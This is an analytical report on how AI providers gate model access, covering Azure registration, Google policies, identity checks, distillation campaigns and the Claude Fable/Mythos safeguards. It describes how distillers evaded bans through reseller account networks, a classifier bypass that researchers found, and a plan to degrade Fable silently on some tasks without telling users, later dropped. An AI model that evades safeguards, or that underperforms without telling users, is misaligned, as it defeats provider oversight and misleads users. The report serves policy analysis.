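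The gateway is also a single point of failure, and it is an attractive target because it can obtain credentials for every vendor. If its control service goes down, the gateway refuses requests instead of letting them through unchecked. It governs only the traffic that passes through it, so the insurer would still need an SCP to stop developers with broad AWS roles from calling Bedrock directly, and a way to find teams that had bought their own vendor keys.

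### The company itself remains unchecked

PayPal's gateway identifies employees through PayPal's own directory and sign-on system. That is good evidence for PayPal, but it gives a model developer no independent reason to trust the company. Like IAM, the gateway would work just as well for a fraudulent firm. To find out who owns a customer, or whether the customer's security testing is legitimate, a provider needs evidence that the customer can't create itself.

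Adding a model to the catalog doesn't entitle the company to use it either. If the vendor hasn't approved the company, every developer's request will pass all six layers and fail at the vendor. Once the vendor has approved the company, the gateway can control who uses that access. For example, if Anthropic approved the insurer's security team under its Cyber Verification Program and the insurer assigned that approval to one workspace, the gateway could send only the security team's requests to that workspace.

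## Registration forms at Microsoft and administrator controls at Google

Microsoft used to vet every company that wanted to call OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure. In mid-2024, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only enterprise customers and partners that Microsoft approved at its "sole discretion" could use the service. The registration form listed uses for each model. Applicants had to attest to every use they planned and could use the service only for those. If the insurer had registered a tool for summarizing claims letters, it would have needed to submit another form before building a chatbot for policyholders.

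By late 2024, Microsoft had opened the models to all Azure customers for any use that its terms and code of conduct allowed, according to its *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers had to submit a form only to change the content filters or abuse monitoring, Microsoft's system for detecting misuse. This was a bigger change than AWS's removal of model activation a year later, because Microsoft had been judging its applicants.

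Microsoft also announced ready-made rules that let customers' administrators restrict which catalog models their staff could deploy (*New enterprise security and governance features in Azure AI for October 2024*, 2024).

### Forms for chosen models

Registration never disappeared completely. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and Microsoft offered it only to approved customers. Microsoft then required registration for a series of later models, most of them listed in Microsoft's release notes:

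| Month | Model | Did an earlier approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | Customers approved for o1-preview joined the waiting list automatically |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview, which operates a mouse and keyboard | No |
| April 2025 | GPT-image-1 | Not stated |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes, for customers with access to o3 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-codex | Yes, for customers with access to models such as GPT-5 |
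| December 2025 | GPT-image-1.5 | Not stated |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Not stated, but it had its own form |

Microsoft required a registration form only for the full GPT-5. The smaller mini and nano versions and the chat version were open to everyone (Brady, 2025, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry*). Microsoft also restricted the new version of its model router, which picks a model for each prompt, because the router could now pick GPT-5 and customers could otherwise have used it to get around the form.

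Most of these requirements have since lapsed. Microsoft's model list from May 2026 mentions no registration for any model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had a restricted launch on Microsoft Foundry, which now includes Azure OpenAI. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, announced on September 3 that it would start in Foundry's Limited Access Program. By the next day, the announcement's web address described the model as generally available, and Microsoft later rewrote the text to say that all customers could use it. OpenAI had also started with selected organizations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), so Microsoft was probably following OpenAI's staged release rather than judging customers itself. Microsoft made GPT-6.2 Astra generally available on November 17, the day it came out (Microsoft, 2026).

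OpenAI's main text models on Foundry therefore no longer seem to need registration. The May list still required it for computer-use-preview, and the release notes still link to a form for GPT-image-1.5, although that entry dates from December 2025. Some functions require separate approval. In May 2026, Microsoft released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, which retrains the model by scoring its answers. The release was labelled "gated GA", meaning generally available but only to approved customers (Microsoft, 2026).

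### Why a model in the catalog may not work

Suppose the insurer wanted GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On Azure, someone normally has to create a deployment before any program can call a model. A deployment is a named instance of the model in the insurer's account, with its own capacity and filter settings. Creating one for GPT-5.4 required approval from Microsoft and permission from the insurer.

Microsoft approved a subscription, an Azure account that groups a company's resources for billing. Without that approval, even the insurer's most senior administrator could not deploy the model.

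The insurer's developer needed a role that allowed deployments, such as Contributor, and the deployment had to comply with Azure Policy, a system of rules about what anyone may create in a subscription. Microsoft supplies a built-in rule that blocks deployments of any model outside a list of approved publishers and model versions. Only someone with the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role can set it, and a new rule needs at least 15 minutes to take effect. Names on the list must match exactly, including capital letters. If an administrator sets the rule to "Audit" instead of "Deny", it reports forbidden deployments without stopping them.

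A model can therefore appear in the catalog and still be unavailable for several reasons:

| Obstacle | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft has not approved the subscription | Microsoft, after the customer submits a form |
| Azure Policy excludes the model | The customer's Owner or Resource Policy Contributor |
| The developer lacks a suitable role | The customer's administrator |
| The subscription has no quota for the model | Microsoft, after a quota request |
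| Microsoft doesn't offer the model in that region | Nobody at the customer, though another region may work |

Developers can easily mistake one of these for another. In *Deploy GPT 5.4 model*, an April 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Sundaram (2026) asked for help with a deployment that had failed with the message "Restricted by admin policy". A Microsoft moderator replied that the customer's own Azure Policy had blocked the deployment, not the model or the quota, so applying to Microsoft again would not have helped. The message included advice to contact an administrator, which made it more helpful than the one Classmethod got from AWS.

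Microsoft applies the same policy to the model router. Its deployment page has a "View blocked" button that lists the excluded models, whereas PayPal's gateway hides this information from developers. Foundry has a preview feature that lets programs call a model by name without a deployment. That could have created a gap like the one at Bedrock's second endpoint, but Microsoft requires callers to have the Foundry User role and still enforces Azure Policy.

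### Who gets approved, and how long it takes

As of July 2025, Microsoft's general Limited Access rules require applicants to choose an intended use from the form's list and give a work email address. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal addresses. It aims to reply within 5 to 10 business days but warns that some reviews take longer.

These rules restrict access to "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team. Other companies may apply, and Microsoft says it will tell them about any program that could make them eligible, but they can't ask to become managed customers. A small security firm with a good reason to use a restricted service could therefore be refused because it doesn't work with an account team.

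It is less clear whether this restriction also covers individual models. Microsoft's policy as of June 2026 explicitly requires customers to be managed or in an eligible program only for changes to filters and abuse monitoring. For restricted models, it says that Microsoft determines the criteria, but it doesn't list them. The GPT-5 announcement was equally vague, saying that Microsoft would grant access according to its eligibility criteria.

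Microsoft publishes no figures on how long applicants wait. People who get a quick answer have little reason to post about it, so complaints on forums are poor evidence of the typical delay. One applicant for GPT-5.4 apparently submitted the form twice and was still waiting, but it is impossible to tell from a single case how common that was.

Many complaints also concern capacity rather than approval. Abid (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 Quota Request Pending for 20+ Days*, describes waiting about 20 days for quota, the limit on how much a subscription can use a model. The wait did not involve a review of whether Abid's planned use was safe. A Microsoft moderator pointed out that Abid's subscription ran on sponsored credits, which might make it ineligible.

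To a developer, waiting for quota can feel the same as waiting for approval. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it needed no registration, but only subscriptions in Microsoft's Tiers 5 and 6 had quota by default, and some others had to request it. A lack of quota can keep a small customer out as effectively as an approval gate, but it gives Microsoft no information about what the customer intends to do. Delays caused by a shortage of computing power shouldn't be attributed to safety checks or treated as evidence that such checks took place.

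Microsoft can also announce a model before it is available to any customer. In *Introducing GPT-5.4 in Microsoft Foundry*, Moneypenny (2026) said on March 5 that the model would be generally available "soon". A customer who tried to deploy it that day could have failed even after submitting every required form.

### Google's organization policies

Google mostly leaves the choice of models to the customer. Its catalog, Model Garden, contains Google's own models and other companies'. By default, anyone with permission to use Google's AI platform can use all of them, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*. An administrator can restrict access with an organization policy, an allow-list or deny-list that applies to the whole company, a folder of projects or a single project. The policy covers everyone in its scope, so the insurer would need IAM permissions to let one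 actuary use a model while refusing it to a colleague in the same project.

Each entry names a publisher, a model and an action. The actions are "predict" (calling a model that Google hosts), "deploy" (setting up a model that has no hosted API) and "tune" (retraining it). So the insurer could let its staff call Gemini 3.5 Flash but not tune it on customers' data.

Policies at different levels can conflict, and Google normally merges them, so that a deny overrides an allow. Suppose the insurer's policies look like this:

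```
Folder for all claims projects
  Deny    calling Gemini 3.5 Flash

One project in the folder
  Allow   calling Gemini 3.5 Flash
```

Google refuses the call if it merges the two policies, but allows it if the project's policy is set to override its parent policies. An SCP on AWS cannot be overridden this way. An insurer that wants a ban to hold on Google's cloud must therefore control who can edit policies at the project level.

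Google also doesn't let customers allow or deny models as a group, so an allow-list can't approve future models by accident, as underwriting's wildcard did on AWS. But a company that wants to ban a supplier has to list each of the supplier's models and add new ones as they appear, up to a limit of 500 entries. The policy doesn't cover models in Google's separate Model Registry, which a company can use for models it has trained or uploaded itself.

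Google is stricter about some features of partner models, which come from companies such as Anthropic. It leaves the models themselves on, but for projects that belong to an organization, it switches off web search and structured outputs (answers in a fixed format that a program can read) until an administrator allows them. AWS could have kept the same off-by-default setting for new models.

A customer must also accept the partner's terms before using a partner model. Someone at the insurer agrees to them when enabling Claude on its Model Garden page, whereas on Bedrock the first call counts as acceptance. The separate step in Model Garden gives the insurer's lawyers a better chance to read the terms before the company accepts them.

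### Do gates belong only on the most capable models?

Microsoft's changes since 2024 test the idea that approval gates belong only on the most capable models. The case against gating the whole service is strong, because most business uses of a text model are harmless and Microsoft was asking every customer to register each one. By restricting GPT-5 and leaving its smaller versions open, Microsoft freed most customers from filling in the form and could concentrate its reviewers on fewer applications.

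Microsoft considered more than general capability when it chose which models to restrict. GPT-image-1 is worse than GPT-5 at writing software, but it can make convincing fake pictures, which GPT-5's open chat version couldn't do by itself. Microsoft's Limited Access rules also cover face identification, speaker recognition and synthetic voices, narrow tools with obvious uses in surveillance or fraud.

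A registration requirement for a particular model also goes out of date. In May 2026, Microsoft still required registration for computer-use-preview, an experimental model from March 2025 that could read only 8,192 tokens at a time. Microsoft listed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without a registration requirement, though both could also operate a computer and handle more than a million tokens. Anyone refused access to the old model could therefore use a much better one instead. If operating a computer is risky enough to justify registration, the requirement should cover every model that can do it.

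It is harder to tell why the other gates ended so soon. Microsoft dropped the requirement for GPT-5 between August 2025 and May 2026, although the model hadn't become less capable. Months of use may have shown that the safeguards worked, or Microsoft may have gained enough computing power to stop rationing access. It gives no reason, and it doesn't publish how many applicants it refused or what misuse it found. The restriction on GPT-6 Astra lasted about a day, which left little time to learn from the first customers.

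Microsoft has been much more consistent about its own safeguards. In mid-2024, late 2024 and June 2026, it required approval to change abuse monitoring or remove content filters. Under the current policy, any customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter blocks it, but needs approval to switch a filter partly or fully off. Some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. (For exemptions from Anthropic's own filters, customers can link a cloud account to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.)

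This gate seems better designed than the ones on individual models. It applies to a small number of customers who want something unusual, and it doesn't go out of date when OpenAI releases a new model. Under it, only customers who want a model with its filters off have to give a reason, so the insurer can summarize claims letters without explaining itself. But if a model were dangerous even with its safeguards on, Microsoft would need to vet customers before giving them any access.

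## Identity checks on ordinary API customers

Microsoft approves customers for particular models or for weaker filters. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their models directly, sometimes verify a customer's identity. These checks can apply to anyone with an account, even an insurer that only summarizes claims letters.

OpenAI started checking the identity of API customers in April 2025. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that some future models would be open only to organizations that had verified themselves with a government-issued ID from a supported country. The research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, thought OpenAI wanted to keep out malicious developers and those from hostile countries, and to tie each developer to a single organization.

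### What the checks involve

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products and models require a business check, some an identity check, and some both. For the business check, a company gives its legal name, address and activities or intended use, and sometimes a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the company for risk. For the identity check, a person photographs their physical ID and may also have to take a selfie.

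Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, run by Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Certain products, features, models and programs | Certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, other safety and compliance measures |
| Accepted IDs | Passports, driver's licenses, ID cards, residence permits, employment authorization cards | Passports, driver's licenses and ID cards, among others |
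| Refused IDs | Scans, digital IDs, student cards, temporary paper IDs | The same |
| Issuing countries | Those OpenAI supports | Most |
| Limit per person | One account or organization | None stated |
| After a failed check | Existing access continues; no manual override | Several attempts, then a help form that staff review |

Neither company gives a full list of triggers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that Anthropic mentions "a few use cases" without naming them. A developer choosing between suppliers therefore can't tell in advance whether Anthropic will ask for a passport.

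Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how the data is used and how long it is kept. Persona holds the ID images and selfies on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can view them there, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. Anthropic shares the data only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page who stores the images, though customers on its forum describe going through Persona too.

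An OpenAI customer that fails the check, or never attempts it, keeps access to the models it already has. But OpenAI retires old models, so an unverified customer would probably have fewer to choose from over time. OpenAI won't explain individual decisions, and it offers retries or appeals only in some cases. Anthropic doesn't say what a customer loses by refusing a check. It can ban an account after one, and Forrester lists grounds including repeated policy violations, underage use and signing up from an unsupported location. Banned customers can appeal to Anthropic.

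### Four facts about a customer

A provider might want to know whether a person is real, whether a company exists, who owns it and where, and what it wants the model for. Documents are good evidence for the first two. If the insurer's lead engineer submits a passport and the company's registration number, OpenAI can be fairly confident that the engineer is real and the company exists. But the claims program then sends its requests with an ordinary credential, and nothing in a request shows that the engineer was involved. The check gives OpenAI a person to hold accountable but doesn't show who is using the account on a given day.

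Purpose is much harder to verify. OpenAI asks about it, but a registration document can't show whether the answer is true, and Anthropic's ordinary check doesn't list it at all. (Anthropic does ask security teams for evidence of their work in its Cyber Verification Program.)

Anthropic made ownership a condition of using Claude in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other regions, but companies based there could still use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The rule does not depend on employees' nationality. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025)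 described Anthropic as the first US AI company to limit sales in this way.

Anthropic's reason was that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their leaders want. Anthropic also worried that such companies would use Claude to train competing models.

Indirect ownership makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives the group only 36% of the London firm, but the group controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts indirect shares, but the wider test of control would presumably cover this case. To apply either test, Anthropic has to know who the owners are. Its verification page asks an organization for a legal name, an address and a registration number, none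 of which identifies the owners by itself.

### What the distillation dispute showed

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

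The labs reached Claude through resellers that spread requests across many accounts, some with Anthropic and some on cloud platforms. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. If only Anthropic had imposed strict checks, the labs could still have reached Claude through cloud platforms. AWS, for example, grants access to Claude as soon as a customer submits a form.

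In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about another campaign. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI lab held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 a day for each account, a number one busy developer could easily produce. Some accounts must have been much busier, but a provider that examined them one at a time could have missed the whole operation.

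Anthropic worked out who was behind the February accounts mainly from their behavior. It compared network addresses and technical details of the requests, and in DeepSeek's case it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Whatever identities the accounts gave at signup evidently did not keep them out.

In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also built better detection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures that Anthropic published in September. Because they cover different periods, the last column converts them to daily averages:

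| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about eighty times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the tighter verification had not stopped the practice.

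These figures don't prove that ID checks fail, because Anthropic didn't say in its February announcement how many of the accounts had passed one. A check on every account might help by making accounts scarce. If the campaign linked to Alibaba had been able to use only 100 accounts, each would have needed about 6,400 conversations a day, which would have been much easier for a provider's monitoring to detect. The drawback is that every honest customer would have to pass the check too.

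The US government made its own accusations on September 8. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. Some of its dates must be wrong, because it places DeepSeek's distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, as one of the models involved.

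China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". EconoTimes says the published figures don't show how much China's AI sector as a whole owes to distillation. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for export controls on China, so independent confirmation of its attributions would be useful.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three actions, none of which involves checking customers' documents. The first is to watch for suspicious behavior, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. The second is for developers, clouds and resellers to compare what they see, since each sees only part of the activity. The third is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This could harm a wrongly suspected customer, who would be less likely to notice a slightly worse answer than a refusal.

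By October, Anthropic had evidence that some defenses work without identifying the customer. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The methods protect Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering, which is especially useful for training other models. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and measured a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

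At a rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends a million requests would still have up to a thousand blocked. Some developers also had to update their software. The results are early and come from Anthropic itself, but they are much better than any it has reported for checks on accounts.

### Two proposals compared with practice

Both companies decide case by case when to ask for an ID. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes fixed tiers instead. Tier 1 would contain deliberately limited systems for learning, which anyone could use anonymously. Tier 2 would be for researchers, developers and businesses, who would have to register and accept identity checks and monitoring that increase with a system's capability. Tier 3 would contain frontier systems, which only vetted organizations could use, and only for vetted purposes.

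A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. Its tier is the highest of the four:

```
Tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A coding agent that works for hours on its own:
Tier = max(2, 3, 1, 2) = 3
```

The hypothetical coding agent here is in Tier 3 only because of its autonomy. Under the proposal, systems that run for long periods with delegated authority move toward Tier 3 even if their capability alone would put them in Tier 2. Such agents are now everyday tools, so applying the rule strictly could require vetting a very large number of ordinary software companies.

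Current practice is looser for the strongest models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity checks resemble the stricter part of Tier 2, but the companies sell some of their strongest models without further checks. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is open to all customers on Microsoft's cloud.

The proposal also differs in putting independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, in charge of defining the tiers and overseeing access. No such body does this for commercial APIs today, and MAIAM acknowledges that it depends on institutions and on a science of evaluation that is still young.

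Distillation also weakens the case for Tier 3, which rests on the host's power to monitor customers and cut them off. If a lab trains its own model on a Tier 3 system's answers and publishes the weights, people can use some of that capability without the host being able to monitor them or cut them off. MAIAM accepts that leaks and developers in other countries would limit its effect, and claims only to make the spread of frontier capability rarer and more expensive.

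Ansari begins with what providers can already do. Authenticated accounts with traceable requests and access control for each customer both receive the highest readiness rating. The rating means only that a major provider has the basic technology in commercial use. It is clearly right by that standard, since both companies run such checks now.

Ansari rates effectiveness separately, and those ratings fit the distillation campaigns well. Of the twenty controls in the survey, thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and only three against one with a state's resources. Companies that can work through tens of thousands of accounts are in the upper half of that range. The ratings are judgments, and a second rater who repeated seven of the readiness ratings agreed exactly on five.

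Ansari also explains why customer checks work less well for APIs than for training runs. A cloud company that rents out computers for training has a few large, identifiable customers whose jobs last for weeks, while an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs.

The dispute also exposes a conflict between two of Ansari's controls. One is to show people a model's reasoning so they can check it for signs of deception or misuse. Distillers want to use that reasoning as training data, and Anthropic's October measures make it harder to obtain. A provider could perhaps show full reasoning only to trusted auditors, but it would then have to verify them.

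### Objections and replies

The privacy objection is that a provider that has seen someone's passport can link their real name to every query from their account. Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs, keeps the images off its own systems and uses them only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations. This limits how far the images spread, but Persona still holds a collection of sensitive images, and customers have to trust both companies. Ansari argues that monitoring of individual queries by regulators would be legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. An identity check at sign-up is much less intrusive, but it would make such monitoring more revealing.

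Document rules can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asks whether a Russian ID rules someone out wherever they live. Read literally, OpenAI's requirement for an ID from a supported country would rule them out. A Russian living in Germany might be able to use a German residence permit, since OpenAI accepts residence permits, but OpenAI also says the ID must come from "your country's government". Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a games studio in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner likewise loses access to Claude, even if it has never misused it.

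Anthropic argues that companies under such control can't refuse their government's demands, so their good intentions don't remove the risk. This is a reasonable argument for barring a large technology group, but a weaker one for barring the games studio, whose use of Claude probably wouldn't interest any intelligence service. Still, Anthropic would struggle to judge every such company separately.

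Mistakes in verification hurt small developers most, because someone working alone, unlike a large company, has no colleague who can try instead. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer working alone describes submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese when the OpenAI account was in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport that had a matching English name. In *Organization could not be verified*, another customer trying to use OpenAI's o3 model had a passport, a driver's license and a national ID all fail. Neither these posts nor the complaints about Microsoft show how often verification fails. OpenAI's limit of one account or organization per person is also awkward for freelancers, who can't verify both their own account and a client's.

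One commenter in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible* argues that bad actors will get around ID checks, leaving honest developers with most of the burden, and that OpenAI should look for bad behavior instead. Forrester adds that customers may move to providers that don't ask for ID, or run their own models.

The commenter seems to be mostly right about distillation. Distillers need a huge number of requests, which gives a provider time to see the pattern, and Anthropic's October results came from better defenses rather than more identity checks. The argument is weaker when a few answers could do serious harm, because a pattern may not appear until it is too late. A verified identity can deter that kind of customer and help investigators afterwards. It also makes a ban harder to escape, since the same person can't simply verify a second account. These are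 good reasons to require ID for a model with unusually dangerous abilities, but not for routine work such as summarizing an insurer's claims letters.

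## One model released in two forms: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic went far beyond ID checks with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it was so good at finding security holes in software and writing code to exploit them that Anthropic didn't offer it to the public. Only organizations Anthropic selected could use it, through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations got access.

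Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the restriction in a response published the same day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Maintainers of open-source software could apply through Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program, but neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers had a public application form for other organizations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) reports that access was limited to an allow-list of organizations, which their AWS account teams would contact. Google Cloud also offered the model to a select group of customers. AWS had dropped model activation less than six months earlier, but this gate was much stricter than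 Bedrock's old Model Access page, and customers couldn't use an IAM policy to get past it.

Companies on the list still had to restrict their own staff's access. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model was available in one region and only through bedrock-mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints. A company whose restrictions covered only the original endpoint would have had none on Mythos, the most dangerous model it could call. In its sample instructions, AWS also told customers to start by generating a long-term API key instead of a safer short-lived token.

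### How the list grew

The list started with about 50 organizations. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in more than fifteen countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

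Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers that maintain code used by other companies and governments, so one partner's repairs could protect many organizations.

The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by then. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, but even after the expansion, the program had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

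### Fable for the public, Mythos for the list

In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it could not release Mythos-level abilities to everyone without highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with the same weights, released on the same day at the same price. Anthropic was able to release Fable so soon by making its safeguards broad instead of precise. As a result, Fable does not handle most biology and chemistry requests or a wide range of security work, including many harmless requests.

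Separate AI systems called classifiers sort the requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how the classifiers handle security requests. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained for the purpose. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is blocked in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, answers instead and the user sees a notice. On the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has opted in to automatic fallback.

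The classifiers also look for distillation and for work on rival frontier models, such as designing AI chips. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic originally planned to make Fable less effective at frontier-model work without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days it changed course, and Mowshowitz quotes its promise that users would see every such fallback. This was a clear improvement, because a developer who isn't told may conclude that the model is bad at the task instead of rephrasing the request or complaining.

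Anthropic lifts only the safeguards in Mythos 5 that would interfere with a user's approved work. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

### One borderline request

Suppose a security engineer at the insurer wants to fix holes in the program that opens attachments to claims letters. The engineer gives the model the program's source code and asks it to find holes that a malicious attachment could exploit. An attacker who had stolen the code could send the same request.

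Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts requests to find vulnerabilities in an ambiguous class, which Fable's classifiers are meant to block along with plainly harmful ones. The outcome depends on which model the engineer uses and how:

| Route | Who can use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | The public | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |
| Fable 5 on the API, default settings | The public | The request fails, with a category such as "cyber" |
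| Fable 5 on the API, fallback switched on | The public | A designated weaker model answers |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 answers |

The insurer isn't a Glasswing partner, so its engineer probably gets an answer from Opus 4.8. How much worse that answer is depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22.

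The gap is narrower for finding flaws, which is all the engineer needs to do. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which uses open-source software, Mythos 5 caused a crash or something worse in 80% of the targets. Anthropic has published two figures for Opus 4.8, 61.5% in June and 38.5% in July. They add up to 100%, so one is probably its failure rate.

Fable also blocks some requests that are much less ambiguous than this one. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin also means someone who gets just past the classifiers is likely to reach only harmless material. A US government order had led Anthropic to suspend both models, and when it brought Fable back at the end of June, it added another classifier to stop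 a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The new classifier stops the bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine coding and debugging more often. Fable might have flagged the engineer's request even if it had only asked why a damaged attachment makes the program crash.

### How much work Fable hands over

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called them "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that some legitimate science and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

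Tests on harder technical work produced much higher rates. Digital Applied (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's system card for the model's work on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The website gmagazine reports Anthropic's results on FrontierBench, a 74-task successor to Terminal-Bench that Anthropic ran on both Fable 5 and the newer Opus 5. ExploitBench, also in Anthropic's system card, measures how far a model can get in attacking the engine that runs web programs in Chrome.

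| Model | Setting | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All use | Under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of trials |
| Fable 5 | FrontierBench | 42% of calls, in 26% of trials |
| Opus 5 | FrontierBench | 5% of calls, in 4% of trials |
| Fable 5 | ExploitBench | 407 of 410 episodes |

The ExploitBench result is what Anthropic wants, since the test consists entirely of attacks. But the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an episode, so Fable usually did some work before they stopped it.

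It would be a mistake to set the 42% beside the 5% and conclude that Anthropic understated the problem. A session can contain one call to the model or hundreds, and it counts as flagged if any of them is. Suppose the insurer's staff have 100 sessions in a day:

```
96 short chats, 5 calls each         480 calls, none flagged
4 coding sessions, 120 calls each    480 calls, 240 flagged

Share of sessions flagged = 4 / 100   = 4%
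Share of calls flagged    = 240 / 960 = 25%
```

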